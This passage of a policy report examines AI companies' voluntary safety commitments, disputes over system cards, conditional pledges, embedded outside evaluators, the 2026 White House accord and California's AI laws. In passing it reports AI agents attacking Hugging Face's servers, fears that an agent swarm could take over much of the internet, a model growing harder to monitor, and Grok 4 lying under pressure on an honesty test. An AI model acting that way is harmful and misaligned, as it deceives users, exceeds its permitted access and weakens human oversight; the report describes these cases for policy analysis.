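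OpenAI scored 83 percent in one study and C+ in the other because Wang's team checked whether a company had taken at least a minimal step towards each promise, while the institute's experts judged whether its precautions were adequate.

Google DeepMind objected that an earlier edition of the index did not reflect all of its safety work. The objection is reasonable for any score based mainly on published documents, but only the company can supply the missing evidence. xAI replied to press questions about the December grades with "Legacy media lies," which appeared to be an automatic message.

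### The Seoul frameworks

The Seoul promise was easier to check because each company had to publish a document by a known date. METR, the testing organisation formerly called ARC Evals, tracks these documents. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that four more companies joined the original sixteen and that twelve had published safety frameworks. This means at most 60 percent of the twenty signatories had published one, and the share could be lower because some of the twelve may not have signed the Seoul commitments.

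The existence of a framework is weak evidence of its quality. SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave scores ranging from 8 to 35 percent. These criteria are much more demanding than the Seoul text, so a low score doesn't mean a company broke its promise.

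Game theory suggested that companies would keep promises with a clear deadline and a public result more often than vague ones. The record only weakly supports this prediction. The safety frameworks promised at Seoul had both, and the largest developers published theirs, but several signatories did not. The White House promises had no deadline, yet their average score was 53 percent, close to the 60 percent for Seoul. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the White House score measures dozens of small steps and the Seoul figure measures a single document.

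### Two disputed cases from 2025

#### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, so people could use the model before they could read the results of Google's safety tests. Google published a short card on 16 April and a fuller one at the end of that month.

Google said that the March version was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety before releasing it, and that it had always planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. Critics replied that a model millions of people can use is a public release, even if the company calls it experimental. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them.

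The wording of the promises allows both readings. The White House text called for a report on every significant new public release but set no deadline, and the Seoul text called for public transparency in similarly general terms. Google probably complied with the literal wording of both. But a large part of a report's purpose is to help customers and outside researchers decide whether a model is safe to use on the day it is released, and a report published three weeks later cannot do that.

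OpenAI also published late. It released its research tool Deep Research in early February 2025 and published the system card about three weeks later. Both delays came while the companies were competing to release new reasoning models, which fits the theory that promises weaken around major launches. However, both companies did publish after short delays.

#### xAI and its draft

xAI published a draft safety framework on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. The draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing, and it did not explain in any detail how the company would choose its safeguards. xAI promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that this deadline had passed without a new version.

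The revised framework appeared on 20 August, more than three months late. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which researchers at rival companies criticised for lacking a system card. xAI does not appear to have explained the delay publicly.

Whether xAI kept its Seoul promise depends on whether a draft counts as a framework. The draft technically met the deadline, but it covered none of xAI's current models, so it could not restrain the company. xAI released it the day the summit opened, so the summit evidently put some pressure on the company. Nothing similar happened in May, when xAI faced a deadline it had set for itself.

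The August version contained numerical limits, though some were lenient. One allowed xAI to release a model that lied in up to half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The Seoul text let each company choose its own thresholds, so a company could keep its promise by choosing a limit its models would easily meet.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

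Some commitments depend on what competitors do. The earliest well-known example is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, and it was meant to encourage cooperation. The charter committed OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

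There is no public record of OpenAI ever invoking this clause. To do so, it would have to judge that a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI, and both judgments would go against its commercial interests. OpenAI wrote the clause when it had no products to sell. By 2025 it had investors, customers and a large contract with Microsoft, so it had far more to lose by stopping in favour of Anthropic or Google.

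In April 2025, OpenAI added a condition to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework: if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

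Anthropic had included a similar clause in its policy in October 2024. Under the clause, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival created a serious danger by going ahead without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would acknowledge this openly and press the US government to regulate.

#### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

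Anthropic's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this pledge. Under the new policy, it would pause for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

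This resembles the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the leading team takes more precautions the further ahead it is. OpenAI and Anthropic have been close competitors since 2025, so neither is likely to have the lead the condition requires. In practice, Anthropic gave up most of the original promise.

Anthropic had changed an earlier promise without referring to rivals. Its 2023 policy sorted models by AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each level, and promised to define level 4 by the time its models reached level 3. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic's policy at the time lacked the promised full definition of level 4.

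An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its policy did define the capabilities that would require level 4 protection. The policy lacked the detailed tests for early warning signs that the 2023 version had also promised. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up document linked from its list of revisions, where few people were likely to see it.

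#### Whether such conditions help

A company that promises to be careful regardless of what its rivals do may lose customers to them without making the world safer. If Anthropic stopped training while OpenAI, Google and xAI continued, the most capable models would still appear, and Anthropic would have less money for safety research and less influence over regulation. Making a promise conditional on what rivals do limits that loss, so a company may be more willing to make one.

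The comparison that Askell and colleagues used shows how this could work. In the earlier example, with payoffs R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = −2, a company needed to be more than 75 percent sure that its rival would cooperate for cooperating to be the better choice. If a clause let the company react quickly when a rival cheats, raising S from −2 to 0.5, it would need to be only about 33 percent sure.

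A single careless developer can release the others from any promise with a clause that depends on competitors' behavior. Suppose that five companies each have an independent 90 percent chance of going a year without releasing a dangerous model that lacks proper safeguards. The chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. In the other 41 percent of cases, every company with such a clause has a reason to relax its safeguards. The company most likely to trigger these clauses may never have made a serious promise itself.

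OpenAI would decide for itself whether the condition for relaxing its safeguards had been met. It would have to judge whether a rival's system was high-risk and whether that system's safeguards were comparable, probably while losing customers to it. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment helps, because outsiders could then challenge the decision. Its promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can relax its safeguards, but ties its standard to the behaviour of the least careful company.

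A better condition would require someone outside the company to confirm that a rival had crossed the line, and restore the old safeguards once the rival improved. The clauses from OpenAI and Anthropic do neither, but they are still better than an absolute promise that a company abandons under pressure, provided the company announces the change.

### The evaluator pledges of September 2026

After the break-in at Hugging Face, leading figures at both companies called for slower development. Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears* on 9 September 2026 that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until developers had common safety standards. He did not think any lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

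Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models, though not stop training them. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan had three steps:

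1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, whether or not rivals did the same. Amodei thought a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In both the essay and the policy it had adopted in February, Anthropic was willing to slow down with others but not alone.

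Sam Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no specific commitment for xAI, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman's reply was a rare case of one developer publicly matching another's promise within days. It was also good for OpenAI's reputation, two months after its agents had attacked another company.

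#### What Anthropic's evaluators can see

Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

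Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material. These terms are more generous to METR than those Anthropic had reportedly sought earlier.

NDTV reported that Anthropic was developing three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio started in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

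METR is not allowed to see model architecture. If a future Claude model became harder to monitor, as GPT-6 Astra did, METR might therefore be unable to tell whether the model's architecture was the cause. Anthropic keeps architecture confidential because it is among the information most useful to competitors.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator, welcomed both companies' commitments but concluded in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither was providing the full employee-like access it had promised. He thought the companies had discovered how costly and inconvenient it was to give outsiders access while protecting their intellectual property. Much less is known about the evaluators' access at OpenAI than at Anthropic, so it is hard to judge how far Altman has carried out his pledge.

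The companies also choose their own evaluators. A reviewer that depends on a developer for continued access might soften its criticism, even if the developer can't veto its report. METR's right to challenge redactions reduces that danger, since Anthropic would have to explain itself publicly if it ended the arrangement after an unfavourable report.

#### Leading by example

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defends making such promises alone. Amodei calls his approach a "race to the top", in which responsible companies attract talented staff and customers and their rivals copy them. He says new Anthropic employees often tell him they joined because of a particular safety practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice.

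Altman's pledge is consistent with this account, though OpenAI had other reasons to make it. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic can lead by example only by staying near the front, which encourages everyone to develop AI faster as well as more carefully. Amodei acknowledged the tension. He maintained that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but outsiders can check few of the amounts.

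By November he was asking for laws as well as voluntary action. He proposed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The first three would require competitors to accept burdens that Anthropic says it already bears. The other two would restrict Anthropic itself, so if the company kept supporting them once Congress began drafting limits, that would be stronger evidence of its intentions.

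### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
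2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the response.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord created no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding".

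Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Inflection and Microsoft had made both earlier sets of promises but did not sign the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, did attend the White House meeting, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. xAI and Nvidia, which do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did sign.

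The accord does not name a common auditor or specify how to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that it also does not define independence. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or leave the most serious risks out of the audit, and still claim to have kept its promise. The gap Desai describes is real, although her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

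The accord at least improves on the promises of 2023 by requiring an outside audit. Wang's team had recommended that future commitments be specific and allow the public to verify them. The accord is partly specific, since it requires each company to appoint an auditor and a board committee. But it does little to help the public verify compliance, because the auditors report to the board and none of the four layers requires the company to publish their findings.

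| Promise | Companies | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 | None | Nobody officially; outside researchers use public documents |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16, later 20 | February 2025 | Nobody officially; METR and others track the frameworks |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | None | Evaluators chosen by each company |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | Added in December 2026 | Auditors chosen by each company |

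On 3 December, two months after the signing, members of Trump's AI task force met representatives of the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, lists the deadlines they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls into practice. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027.

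The companies made a softer promise about their boards: they "will aim to" have an independent committee review compliance by the end of January. The White House has not announced a penalty for missing any of these dates. The government's new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the report is on time, it will appear around the start of February, just after the companies' last deadline.

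## Public disputes over safety practice, regulation and government contracts

Voluntary safety promises carry no fines, so public criticism is often the main penalty for breaking them, and some of it comes from employees of rival companies. In July 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing a model without a safety report. The leading companies also took different sides on California's AI bills, and other disputes involved the courts and the US Defense Department.

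A competitor's complaint can be sincere, accurate and good for business at the same time. Its source also matters, because the public can learn what a company wants from its chief executive's letter to a governor, but a researcher posting on social media speaks only for themselves and may disagree with their employer.

### Grok 4 and the missing system card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. That same week an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", for which xAI apologised. Grok 4 had related faults. When a user asked for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up the "MechaHitler" joke. When a user asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Elon Musk had said on the subject. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the changes.

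xAI released the model without a system card. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor, but that "it's not about competition". He called the affair "completely irresponsible", according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, and complained that xAI had released no information about tests for dangerous capabilities.

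Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's lack of safety reporting "reckless" and a break with other major developers' practice. He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results warranted more safeguards.

xAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether a system card existed, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. His reply answered those who suspected that xAI had skipped the tests, but not the complaint that it had published nothing.

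#### What xAI published later

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, exactly six weeks after the release, and was the company's first. It judged the overall risk of malicious use and loss of control to be low. It also contained results that outsiders would have wanted to see in July:

- On a test of solving problems in virology experiments, the consumer version of Grok 4 scored 71 percent, compared with 22.1 percent for human experts. xAI had added filters against help with biological and chemical weapons.
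- On the MASK test of honesty, Grok 4 lied in 43 percent of cases, even with instructions to be honest.
- With its safeguards on, the model answered at most 1 percent of clearly harmful requests, including those that used jailbreaks.
- In a separate test of harmful tasks that require a series of actions, the figure was 14 percent.

xAI's safety framework, published the same day, set its limit for MASK at half of all cases, so the company probably knew when it announced the limit that Grok 4 would pass.

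The card does not show what xAI had tested before the launch, which was Marks's question. It describes the versions available to customers in August and gives no dates for the tests. xAI had changed the model's instructions since July. According to the card, such instructions account for much of the model's good behaviour, so the July version might have scored worse. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published in September, states that the company tested that model before release.

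Microsoft, which sold Grok 4 to its cloud customers, also tested the model itself. It found Grok 4 less aligned than the other models it had evaluated and sold in the same way, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, according to its *Grok 4* product page. xAI reported nearly perfect scores on jailbreak tests, but the two companies may have used different instructions and filters, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Microsoft's criticism is more credible than a rival's because it was warning people about a product it was trying to sell them. However, it also sold competing models, so it could expect to keep many of the customers who decided against Grok 4.

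#### A norm or a commercial attack

Barak and Marks asked xAI for a document that their own employers normally published. Barak also openly acknowledged his conflict of interest. Both facts support his claim that his motive was not commercial. There is no public evidence that either employer asked its researcher to speak.

Their employers' records were not perfect, though. OpenAI and Google had each published a card about three weeks late earlier that year, and xAI's delay turned out to be twice as long. Barak and Marks's criticism was fair in July, when nobody outside xAI knew whether it would ever publish a card, but the difference between xAI and its rivals was smaller than it seemed then.

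It is harder to tell whether the criticism worked. xAI's revised safety framework had been overdue since May, and the company had agreed that summer to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI. The Grok 4 model card mentions customers in the EU. Any of these pressures could have led xAI to publish in August, and the company has not said which did.

Peer criticism may also do more to get a document published than to improve it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an online critique published two weeks later, argued that the framework did very little to reduce risk. A weak document is harder to criticize than a missing one, because judging its quality takes expertise and the developer can dispute the judgment.

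xAI kept publishing. Its framework of December 2025 opens by stating that it complies with California's new AI safety law, so xAI (2025) by then had a legal reason to publish as well as a reputation to protect. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, hacking and manipulation. The card for Grok 4.5 has a different emphasis, and xAI gives its primary purpose as describing what the model can do and where it is most useful.

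OpenAI and Anthropic had no known safety cooperation with xAI that the quarrel could have ended. Anthropic cut off xAI's access to Claude six months later, but reportedly for commercial reasons.

### California's first bill

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, would have required the developers of the most expensive models to adopt a plan for preventing catastrophes, undergo audits and tell the truth about their tests. If a model caused serious harm, the quality of the plan would have affected the developer's liability.

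OpenAI and Anthropic each sent a letter about the bill on 21 August. OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that weapons risks were a national security matter and that federal agencies had the necessary expertise. He also feared that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

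Kwon cited the White House commitments of 2023 as part of the existing federal effort. The companies that made them had meant them to last only until regulation arrived, but OpenAI was now using them to argue against regulation. OpenAI did support some oversight, including a bill in Congress to give the federal AI Safety Institute a legal basis. But the institute tested models only with developers' agreement and could not require them to do anything.

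Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on Anthropic's behalf that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Anthropic (2024) agreed that national security was in theory a federal matter, but doubted that Congress would act in time. It also argued that promises were not enough, because some companies had no safety plan, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its plan or its tests.

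Anthropic had helped to weaken the bill before it gave this qualified support. It obtained many of the amendments it requested, including ones that removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and greatly narrowed the powers to punish companies before any harm occurred. Anthropic argued that rigid rules would soon be outdated because the field was changing so fast. The amendments also reduced the burden on Anthropic, so its letter is weaker evidence that it was willing to accept costs than support for the original bill would have been.

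#### Employees who disagreed with their employers

On 9 September about 120 current and former employees of AI companies published a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signatures, 37 of them from people who then worked for companies that opposed the bill.

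Google and Meta had both written to Wiener with concerns about SB 1047, ThePrint reported. Musk had praised it, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist*, an appeal by the bill's supporters.

| Company | Position of the company or its head | Known signers of the staff statement |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Raised concerns | 19 employees of Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI | Opposed the bill | 15 employees |
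| Meta | Warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI | 3 employees |
| Anthropic | Judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Co-founder Chris Olah, among others |
| xAI | Musk praised the bill | Head of legal Rob Keele |

The 37 signers risked annoying their employers, which makes their statement better evidence of sincere concern than a post about a rival. But they were a small minority of those companies' employees, and they had a personal interest in the part of the bill that would have protected employees who reported dangers.

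The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the whistleblower provisions in their lengthy letters objecting to the bill. OpenAI pointed to its own whistleblower policy. Anthropic did address the provisions and thought they were too broad and open to abuse, so it may have disagreed with its own staff on this point more than its general support for the bill suggests.

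Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings.

### The second bill and the European code

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, based on their report. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it would place these main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models:

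1. Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it.
2. Publish a transparency report, with a summary of the risk assessments, no later than the day a new frontier model is deployed.
3. Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if somebody's life is in danger.
4. Give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns about serious dangers.

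These duties would turn several of the companies' voluntary promises into law, with fewer gaps. Under the committee's analysis, deployment meant making a model available to a third party. A large developer would therefore have struggled to argue, as Google had with Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a public version was experimental and did not yet need a report. A developer of that size that released a frontier model the way xAI had released Grok 4 would have broken the law upon release.

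Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025 and was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. It was also the only frontier developer on the committee's official list of supporters. The list of opponents included several trade associations but no frontier developers. Companies can oppose a safety bill through a trade association rather than in their own name, so the official lists may not show every company's position.

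Anthropic's argument for the bill closely followed the theory of the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic (2025) warned that without a law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A law would assure each developer that its rivals had to disclose too. Anthropic also acknowledged that the bill would mostly formalise what it and several competitors already did. The bill would therefore require little change from Anthropic and would restrain any rival that did less.

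The penalty was small compared with the gains from breaking the law. The original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million per violation, but by September the maximum was $1 million. Anthropic's projected revenue for the end of that year was about $1 million an hour. A fine of that size would not deter a company that hoped to win large customers with an early release, though an official finding that it had broken a safety law might cost it more. The legislature had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

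#### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. Its public letter to Newsom of 11 August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, did not mention the bill. In it, Chris Lehane instead asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed a framework such as the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency.

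OpenAI had already arranged to do both. Lehane wrote that the company was the first American AI company to announce it would sign the European code, and that it had committed to letting the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models. His proposal would therefore have added few duties for OpenAI.

There was a reasonable argument for letting developers satisfy California's requirements through an agreement with a federal agency. Federal agencies have access to secret information and security expertise that a state lacks, and a company that has to satisfy several regulators may spend more on paperwork without becoming any safer. But a federal agreement might cover only private testing, so a developer could have satisfied California without publishing a safety framework or reporting its incidents to the state.

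The companies split differently over the European code. Most of the large developers signed it, including OpenAI, but xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta, which objected to the rules themselves, refused to sign. OpenAI's Lehane acknowledged that the code's requirements resembled many of those being discussed in California. OpenAI's objection to SB 53 therefore seems to have been mainly about which government should make the rules and how many sets of rules a company should have to follow.

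#### Whether the split damaged cooperation

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about SB 53 while completing their cross-evaluation. Lehane sent his letter 16 days before they published their findings about each other's models, and Anthropic endorsed the bill 12 days after publication. Neither company withdrew from the exercise or from the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement. Anthropic cited that agreement in its endorsement as an example of how sharing safety information "strengthens rather than weakens our work".

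Cooperation between the companies could survive this dispute more easily than one over access to models. Neither company accused the other of breaking a contract, and SB 53 would have imposed the same duties on both. Different people were also involved, since OpenAI's policy staff wrote to the governor while its safety researchers wrote the report on Claude.

### OpenAI's change of position in 2026

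Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Less than a year later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, so that they would notice if a model broke into a computer system. It also wanted stricter security throughout development.

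The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents a month earlier had exposed a gap in the law. Lawmakers had narrowed SB 53 in 2025 so that several kinds of incident counted only if they caused actual harm. In the committee's version, loss of control over a model was a critical incident only if it caused death or injury. Hundreds of agents had attacked another company's servers but caused neither, which is probably why California officials decided the attack did not have to be reported.

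Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells tools for controlling AI systems, told Fortune that the stricter rules might create a "moat" around established developers, because OpenAI had the staff and computing power to comply and smaller competitors might not. OpenAI had made the same point in 2025, when it warned Newsom that start-ups often could not absorb the costs of compliance. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between the two views.

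The objection about start-ups depends on whom the new rules would cover. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and if California kept that limit, the rules would mainly burden companies such as Anthropic, Google and Meta. OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Like most rules that solve a prisoner's dilemma, a law that imposed similar costs on OpenAI's large rivals would protect its position and also reduce the advantage that any of them could gain by skimping on safety.

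OpenAI later supported other California bills. In a letter of 28 August, OpenAI (2026) backed SB 1119, which sets safety rules for children's use of companion chatbots. It also supported SB 813 and AB 1405, two bills on independent auditors that Newsom signed on 9 September, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). On the same day it urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. Anthropic had taken a similar position on SB 53 a year earlier, saying that federal rules would be best but that California should not wait for them.

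#### What the auditing laws require

Developers gave up little by supporting the auditing laws, because the laws regulate auditors and do not require any AI company to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that an audit is optional, although having one may reduce a company's legal liability. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that audits are mandatory.

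AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI rules to register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the previous 12 months.

These rules partly define independence, which the White House accord of September 2026 does not, but the accord's deadline for hiring an auditor falls two years before California's registration rule takes effect. On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that brings some of the state's deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raises the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers inside frontier companies, which would bring the pledge that Anthropic and OpenAI made that month closer to a public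 requirement.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because national and international standards were still developing. In 2024, Anthropic worried that badly designed state rules for auditors would draw audits away from the most important dangers. It also named outside auditors as one way to keep regulation flexible, so by 2026 it was not far from OpenAI on the principle of outside auditing.

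Six days after Newsom signed the laws, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The summer's incidents had given all the companies a reason to support outside checks, so their cooperation did not necessarily result from agreement about regulation.

### The lawsuit and the defence dispute

Musk's dispute with OpenAI went to trial, and he lost in May 2026. OpenAI and xAI had no known safety arrangement that the lawsuit could have interrupted.

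Court proceedings can reveal facts that a company would not volunteer. One example is Musk's admission about how xAI trained Grok, which OpenAI later held against Cursor's new owner. OpenAI and xAI both signed the White House accord, however, and OpenAI kept supplying Cursor in the end. The hostility between Musk and Sam Altman made dealings between their companies slower and more guarded, but it did not prevent them.

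In early 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Defense Department. That March, Goldman (2026) wrote in Fortune about the feud between Anthropic and OpenAI, recalling that OpenAI had removed explicit bans on military and warfare uses from its policies in 2024. She also quoted Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. When he left in 2024, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI. He then joined Anthropic.

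Goldman observed that the current approach to AI safety assumes that companies and governments will act with restraint. That assumption is weakest where a developer sets its own limits and a customer can choose another supplier. If one company refuses a military use and a competitor permits it, the customer may switch suppliers. The first company then loses the contract and the use goes ahead. Similarly, a developer that pauses alone may only give up its place to a rival.

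The feud coincided with the unconfirmed agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic on a second round of mutual testing. The feud may have made agreement harder, but no account of the talks gives it as a reason. By September the two companies were working together again.

### Open criticism and confidential warnings

One argument for public criticism between rivals is that little else holds a developer to a voluntary promise. Customers rarely read system cards, and regulators had few powers over frontier models before SB 53. Researchers at a competing company have the expertise to notice a missing test and, unlike the developer's own staff, do not risk being fired for mentioning it. Amodei argued more generally in his 2024 letter that publishing safety practices would create accountability, help companies learn from each other and encourage a "race to the top".

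The opposing view is that public criticism erodes the trust on which confidential warnings depend. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw will be tempted not to tell its competitors if it expects their staff to use the admission against it in public. A member of the Frontier Model Forum that lost confidence in the others could stop sending warnings without outsiders noticing.

Both views can be right, because they concern different kinds of information. California's expert group recommended that companies publish general information about risks but disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, after notifying those who can fix them. The trade associations that opposed SB 53 quoted this passage to argue that the bill demanded too much disclosure. The recommendation works equally well as a rule for what developers disclose about their rivals. Publishing a working jailbreak that a competitor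 had reported in private would help attackers and betray a confidence, while complaining publicly about a missing system card does neither, because everyone can already see that it is missing.

Barak and Marks did not cross that line, since they relied on public information. They also had no obvious private alternative, because xAI did not belong to the Forum and did not answer a journalist's questions about the system card. A private message to someone at xAI might still have worked and would have caused less resentment, but the company could have ignored it without facing any pressure.

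No developer is publicly known to have left a safety arrangement because a rival's staff criticised it. This is only mildly reassuring, because the harshest criticism was aimed at xAI, which had few such arrangements to leave, and members of the Forum have mostly been more polite about each other. If criticism does make companies more cautious with each other, the most likely effect is that someone quietly decides not to send a warning to a rival.
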